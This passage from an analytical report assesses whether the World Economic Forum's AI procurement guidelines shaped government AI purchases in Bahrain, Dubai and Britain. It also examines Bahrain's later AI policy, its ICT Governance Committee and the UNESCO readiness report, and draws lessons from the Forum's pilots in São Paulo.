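Unlike iGA, DEWA wanted AI from the start and issued an RFP. Bidders had a month to respond and could ask questions at a conference. DEWA scored them on seven criteria, giving the most weight to technical quality and AI capability, and reviewed a demonstration or prototype from each. It was also stricter with its data. It removed personal information and encrypted the rest, so vendors saw only the data's structure, which was enough to build a prototype. Bahrain's vendors needed the data itself, because a model can't learn labour-market trends from its structure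 alone.

DEWA took five months to get from the business case to a preferred bidder, which it considered too slow. Bahrain's reported two months cover only the work on the proofs of concept, so they don't show that its process was faster.

DEWA responded by working with the Forum and the Dubai Future Foundation to create a purchasing track for AI. The track has standard RFP templates, a definition of AI, a list of pre-approved suppliers and a committee of specialists from several departments. The committee resulted from the Dubai workshop in October 2019. Dubai's supplier list is much like the one that had limited competition in Bahrain, but DEWA also planned to keep looking for new vendors at conferences and information sessions.

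The World Economic Forum does not report whether the chatbot saved managers time or whether the new track was faster than the old one.

### The British trials

The World Economic Forum's *Pilot* names two British teams that tried out the guidelines, one at the Food Standards Agency and one at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy. Neither appears among the workbook's five case studies.

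The Food Standards Agency later built an AI tool to predict which food businesses were most likely to break hygiene rules, so that local councils could inspect them first. In *FSA*, a case study from June 2023, the agency reports that it carried out three risk and impact assessments but decided not to use the tool, for several reasons including competing priorities. The agency based its approach on guidance from the Alan Turing Institute and does not mention the Forum. This may be a different project from the one in the pilot.

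The workbook's British case comes from another body, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA). It supervises Britain's compulsory vehicle inspection, the MOT, in which 66,000 testers at 23,000 garages carry out 40 million tests a year. DVSA wanted to know which garages were most likely to carry out tests badly. It described the problems it wanted to solve in its invitation to tender and did not ask for AI. As in Bahrain, the agency learned only from the suppliers what AI could do.

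One supplier built a model that grouped garages by their behaviour over three months, such as how long their tests took, when they did them and whether the results were as expected. Another helped test it. DVSA used the groups to give each garage a risk score and checked the model against garages and testers it already knew were doing things wrong. A person still decides whether to act on a score.

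Examiners' preparation time for enforcement visits fell by 50%. This is the only measured result in the workbook's four government cases, the fourth of which covers India's patent office. The Forum does not give the original number of hours or the period compared, and shorter preparation does not prove that examiners choose the right garages. The Forum also reports more disciplinary action against garages but gives no number. It admits that DVSA did not plan fully for maintaining the system and had to train staff to do so afterwards.

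| | Bahrain: labour-market portal | Dubai: managers' chatbot | UK: garage risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI in the original request** | No | Yes | No |
| **Way of buying** | Pre-approved cloud vendors | RFP with prototypes or demonstrations | Tender for digital services |
| **Time reported** | About two months for the proofs of concept | Five months to choose a bidder | None |
| **Measured result** | None | None | 50% less preparation time |

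### Did the guidelines shape the purchases?

The World Economic Forum presents the case studies on its workbook page as lessons from "piloting the guidelines", but there is little to support this for DVSA. The agency was not one of the two British pilot teams, and the Forum does not claim that DVSA officials used the guidelines when they bought the system. The fall in preparation time is evidence that AI can help to target inspections, but not that the guidelines work.

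The guidelines clearly had an effect in Dubai, because the workshop led to the committee, whose job includes checking that RFPs follow the guidelines. But these changes were a response to the chatbot purchase, so they aren't evidence that the guidelines shaped that purchase.

The Dubai case also shows that the Forum's table can count a guideline as "successfully implemented" because the buyer's existing practice agreed with it. The Forum credits DEWA with fitting its purchase into a national AI strategy, and cites a five-year roadmap that DEWA drew up immediately after the UAE announced that strategy in about October 2017. The UAE's announcement came nearly a year before the Forum announced that it would write guidelines.

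The Bahraini verdict could be of the same kind. iGA's cloud track already existed, Bahrain's data protection law was binding anyway, and the project did not start with AI, so at first nobody had a reason to consult guidelines for buying AI. The Forum's account does not identify any decision that iGA made differently because of the guidelines.

Some evidence points the other way. iGA was in contact with the Forum from at least July 2019, and the guidelines recommend precautions like the task force and the outside consultant. The table of verdicts also quotes some recommendations in slightly different words from the final text, which suggests that somebody compared the purchase with an earlier draft, though they could have done so during the purchase or after it.

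iGA itself described a broader benefit. In the World Economic Forum's *Challenges & Opportunities*, it says that taking part "allowed us to review our technology procurement across the government". It gives no findings from this review. The only changes that the case study reports are the plans to add vendors to the cloud track and to give it lump-sum funds. Both fix problems that iGA ran into during the purchase, and it would have had good reason to fix them without any guidelines.

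## What Bahrain adopted afterwards and how outsiders have judged it

When Bahrain joined the project in 2019, iGA's chief executive, Al Qaed, said that Bahrain and the Forum would build up knowledge that every other country could use, according to Startup Bahrain. The three pages in the Forum's workbook are a small start on that. Bahrain has since added its own procurement guidelines and, in 2025, a national AI policy.

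### The Bahrain AI Procurement Guidelines

The Government of Bahrain describes the 20-page guidelines on its national portal in one sentence, as meant "to regulate the procurement of AI solutions by the Government Sector". The entry gives no publication date or issuing body and does not explain how the guidelines differ from the Forum's text. The government had already listed them in the same words by October 2023.

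The guidelines are probably advisory. The word "regulate" suggests that ministries have to follow them, but the listing names no decree or decision that would make them binding. The portal often cites one where it exists. For instance, Bahrain.bh's *Committees contributing to the development of ICT and digital transformation* gives the number and year of the decision behind most of the committees it covers.

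The date of the guidelines is less certain. On its main AI page, updated in November 2025, the Government of Bahrain states that in 2020 the country published new guidelines for buying AI. It says the Forum's centre produced them, working closely with EDB and iGA on the design. It also counts Bahrain among the first nations to implement AI procurement guidelines, and links to a PDF of 12 pages, not 20. The shorter file may be a summary, another edition or the Forum's text. If it is the Forum's text, "published" may mean only that the toolkit came out in June 2020 with a Bahraini case in it.

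The claim that Bahrain implemented the guidelines matters more, but the government gives no example of a purchase that used them. The same page describes several AI systems in public use, including one that analyses satellite images to detect building violations and another that monitors the country's palm trees. The Forum's advice on bias, explanations and appeals would suit the building system well, because a false alarm could put a property owner under investigation. But the government does not say whether it bought or built either system or whether anyone consulted the guidelines, and it cites no tender or Tender Board circular that refers to them.

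### The national AI policy

iGA launched the National Policy for the Use of Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2025, as it announced in iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025). The text dates from May. The Kingdom of Bahrain's *UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Methodology Report* (2025), which applies a method developed by the UN's education, science and culture agency, describes the policy's four pillars: legal compliance, AI use and adoption, public education, and cooperation at home and abroad. Purchasing is not a pillar of its own, though a ministry that buys AI is presumably adopting it.

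The policy addresses officials, legislators, academics, companies and citizens who use digital services. This list identifies the policy's readers more than it assigns duties, so it does not specify what a ministry must do before signing a contract.

The Kingdom of Bahrain also cites the data protection law, the law on state information and documents, and the open data policy as examples of national rules with which the policy is aligned. The list omits the procurement guidelines, which is odd if they regulate how the government buys the technology that the policy covers, but these are only examples.

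Alongside the policy, Bahrain adopted an ethics manual from the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Gulf monarchies. The manual's principles include human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and explainable results. They overlap with the Forum's guidelines, but an official who knows that results should be explainable still has to work out what to ask a vendor for. The Forum's workbook has sample wording for such requests, so the manual and the procurement guidelines would be more useful together.

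Two further measures were still unfinished in November 2025. One was a national AI strategy, which the Kingdom of Bahrain described as a draft on 12 November and the government expected to publish by December. Under the Forum's guideline 3, a buyer should read the national strategy before writing an RFP, but Bahraini ministries had only the draft. On its AI page, updated on 13 November, the Government of Bahrain calls the strategy and related policies a "visionary roadmap".

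A draft AI law could change government buying more than the policy does. It would give people a right to compensation for damage caused by AI and hold the system's owner or operator responsible. A ministry running a vendor's product could well count as its operator, and would then have a strong reason to insist on the documentation and testing that the Forum only recommends. The draft would also forbid full reliance on AI in life-critical decisions. Parliament was still reviewing it more than 18 months after the newspaper Al Ayam reported that the Shura Council, the upper house, was moving towards approval.

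### The committee that reviews IT purchases

Bahrain's ICT Governance Committee, which dates from 2011, eight years before the pilot, could apply the guidelines. It reviews technology projects and purchase requests from across the government. According to Bahrain.bh, it sets technology standards, monitors work plans, examines costs and approves purchase requests. The stated purpose of the approvals is to lower operating costs. The committee's listed duties do not mention AI, bias or effects on the public.

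The Kingdom of Bahrain goes further and credits the committee with ensuring that AI projects are transparent and fit national priorities. The committee's listed duties could be read broadly enough to cover this, but there is little evidence of how it does so.

The committee began its third term in August 2025, after a decision by the interior minister. iGA's *Government Procurement Requests Valued at BD2 Million Discussed at 1st meeting* (2025) reports that the committee considered requests worth about 2 million dinars ($5.3 million) at its first meeting. According to News of Bahrain, senior representatives of the education, finance and health ministries, the Prime Minister's Office and the University of Bahrain were among those at one of the committee's meetings.

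iGA's *Government Procurement Requests Valued at BD2 Million Discussed at the 4th meeting* (2025) gives a good idea of the committee's work. The requests that November included:

- a system for managing samples and genetic data in the Bahrain Genome Project;
- a register of the education ministry's fixed assets;
- a call centre for the justice ministry;
- new surveillance cameras and control-room equipment for the same ministry.

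Khalid Almutawa, a deputy chief executive of iGA, chaired the meeting. He appears to be the iGA director whom the Forum thanked in its toolkit, so he probably knew the Forum's guidelines. But iGA does not mention the guidelines, or any other test that the committee applied to the requests. It summarises each project's expected benefits without stating whether the committee approved, changed or rejected the project.

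The justice ministry wanted the cameras for "proactive monitoring" and faster responses to incidents. Modern camera systems often come with software that recognises faces or flags unusual behaviour, but iGA does not say whether this one does. If nobody asks, such a system can be approved as an ordinary equipment upgrade, much like the welfare software Zick and colleagues heard about. The committee sees requests from many ministries, so it could ask all of them whether their purchases include such software.

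AI has also come before the committee openly. iGA's *ICT Governance Committee reviews BHD 4 million in government procurement requests* describes a public health strategy that relies partly on AI. In December 2025 the committee considered a digital forensic laboratory for the Public Prosecution, according to iGA's *Government procurement requests valued at BD3 Million discussed at 5th meeting* (2025). An error in either field could do serious harm. Both sources are press releases, and the committee may ask harder questions in its meetings than iGA reports.

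iGA's own position is awkward. Its executives chair the committee, while the agency also buys systems, builds them and writes AI policy. A ministry's request gets a review from outside the ministry, but a request from iGA would come before a committee with an iGA executive in the chair.

### The UNESCO readiness report

The independent critics of the guidelines, Sanchez-Graells, and Zick and colleagues, judged the text, not Bahrain's use of it. The Forum, which wrote the guidelines, judged the Employability Skills Portal. The UNESCO report is best read as a self-assessment, because Bahrain's government had a large part in producing it. iGA led the work and coordinated nearly 50 other public bodies, which filled in forms about their own readiness. UNESCO supplied the method and a friendly foreword.

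Its passage on procurement takes up less than a page. The Kingdom of Bahrain reports that it has guidelines for acquiring AI and describes them as follows:

- AI systems must meet legal and ethical standards.
- Buyers assess the risks of vendors and their technology.
- Purchases need approval beforehand, to keep them in line with national objectives.
- The criteria for choosing a vendor cover ethics as well as technical ability.
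- Regular reviews continue after deployment.

This system is good on paper, but the two references given for it, dated 2021 and 2024, both point to the same general page of procurement guidelines and templates. That page belongs to the National Enterprise Architecture, which Bahrain.bh's *Data Interoperability* describes as a framework of principles, policies and standards for government entities, governed by the ICT Governance Committee. The approval step may therefore be a new name for the committee's ordinary review of IT purchases.

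The passage does not mention the Forum, the 2019 pilot or the portal. It cites no example or audit of an AI purchase that went through these steps. None of the report's seven main recommendations concerns procurement. This may be because Bahrain's rules seemed to need no improvement, but such a short treatment suggests that they were not examined closely.

The report is much more open about how hard it was to produce. According to the Kingdom of Bahrain, many participants, "especially within iGA", were working on AI strategy for the first time and had gaps in their knowledge of the technology, its ethics and its governance. Some public bodies did not see what AI had to do with their sector, and a lack of basic knowledge led to late and inconsistent forms.

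This was about six years after the Manama workshop. The Forum's guidelines call for a team that understands machine learning and its ethics. If many public bodies lacked that knowledge in 2025, it is hard to believe that AI procurement guidelines had been in wide use across the government since 2020. However, strategy is a different job from purchasing, and iGA may have had a few experienced buyers whom the exercise didn't involve.

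The report also shows that the lack of data-sharing rules, which had complicated the portal project, was still a problem. Bahrain was now planning a National Data Sharing Framework for 2026, and UNESCO's foreword lists speeding up work on it among the country's remaining challenges.

### What the Forum learned in Brazil

In its 2022 review of the toolkit, the World Economic Forum mentions Bahrain only in passing and draws its lessons from two pilots in São Paulo. This review is also a self-assessment, because the Forum's Brazilian centre ran both pilots in 2021, and leaders from the two buyers, a subway company and a hospital complex, signed the foreword with the Forum's head of AI.

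The subway company Metrô de São Paulo carries more than five million passengers a day. It wanted a system that used cameras and sensors to monitor its tracks and predict when they needed maintenance. Metrô chose a procedure for commissioning technology that is not yet on the market, so that a supplier could build a prototype first. It also carried out what the Forum calls Brazil's first algorithmic impact assessment, a structured study of the harm a system might do. An independent board of specialists assessed the project's risks and helped narrow the gap in knowledge between buyer and supplier. Bahrain had hired a legal consultant for its portal, a narrower kind of help.

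The hospital complex, Hospital das Clínicas, had a more basic problem. It ran more than 60 separate IT systems and wanted to connect them so that it could use its data for teaching and research. This led it to create new departments, reorganise old ones and introduce a new platform with better privacy standards.

The Forum concluded that the toolkit needed a "phase zero", in which a government checks its infrastructure, data, staff and organisation before it tries to buy AI. The 2020 guidelines cover part of this by telling buyers to find out what data they have, but they assume an agency that is nearly ready. The Forum also warned that a government without usable data is more likely to buy from established companies that already have their own data. iGA's task force dealt with the data problem for one project, but the readiness report suggests that much of Bahrain's government still needed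 to go through phase zero.

Metrô tested guidelines 1, 4, 7 and 10, and the hospital tested 5, 6 and 8. Neither formally tested guideline 2 on public benefit and risk, though Metrô's impact assessment addressed some of the same issues. Neither tested guidelines 3 or 9. The advice in guideline 9 on testing after delivery is among the most specific to machine learning and the least tried.

Brazil also shows that procurement rules can miss many AI systems. The World Economic Forum cites a count by the transparency group Transparência Brasil, which found that public bodies had built at least 33 of their 44 AI tools themselves. The Forum therefore advised governments to extend impact assessments and similar checks to tools that public bodies build themselves.

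Bahrain could face a similar gap if iGA builds more of its AI through its own programmes, because guidelines for buying AI would then cover less of what the government uses. iGA's innovation hub helps public bodies and universities turn AI prototypes into pilot systems. A separate iGA training programme for technical graduates is partly meant to reduce spending on outside IT contracts. According to the Kingdom of Bahrain, the programme's first 143 participants contributed to more than ten digital projects.

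The World Economic Forum called the earlier pilots successful but wrote that more evidence was needed that public buying can steer the market towards safe and ethical AI. It proposed a common set of indicators, grouped under six pillars, for comparing pilots between countries. The Bahraini case came out two years earlier and has no measured results to compare.
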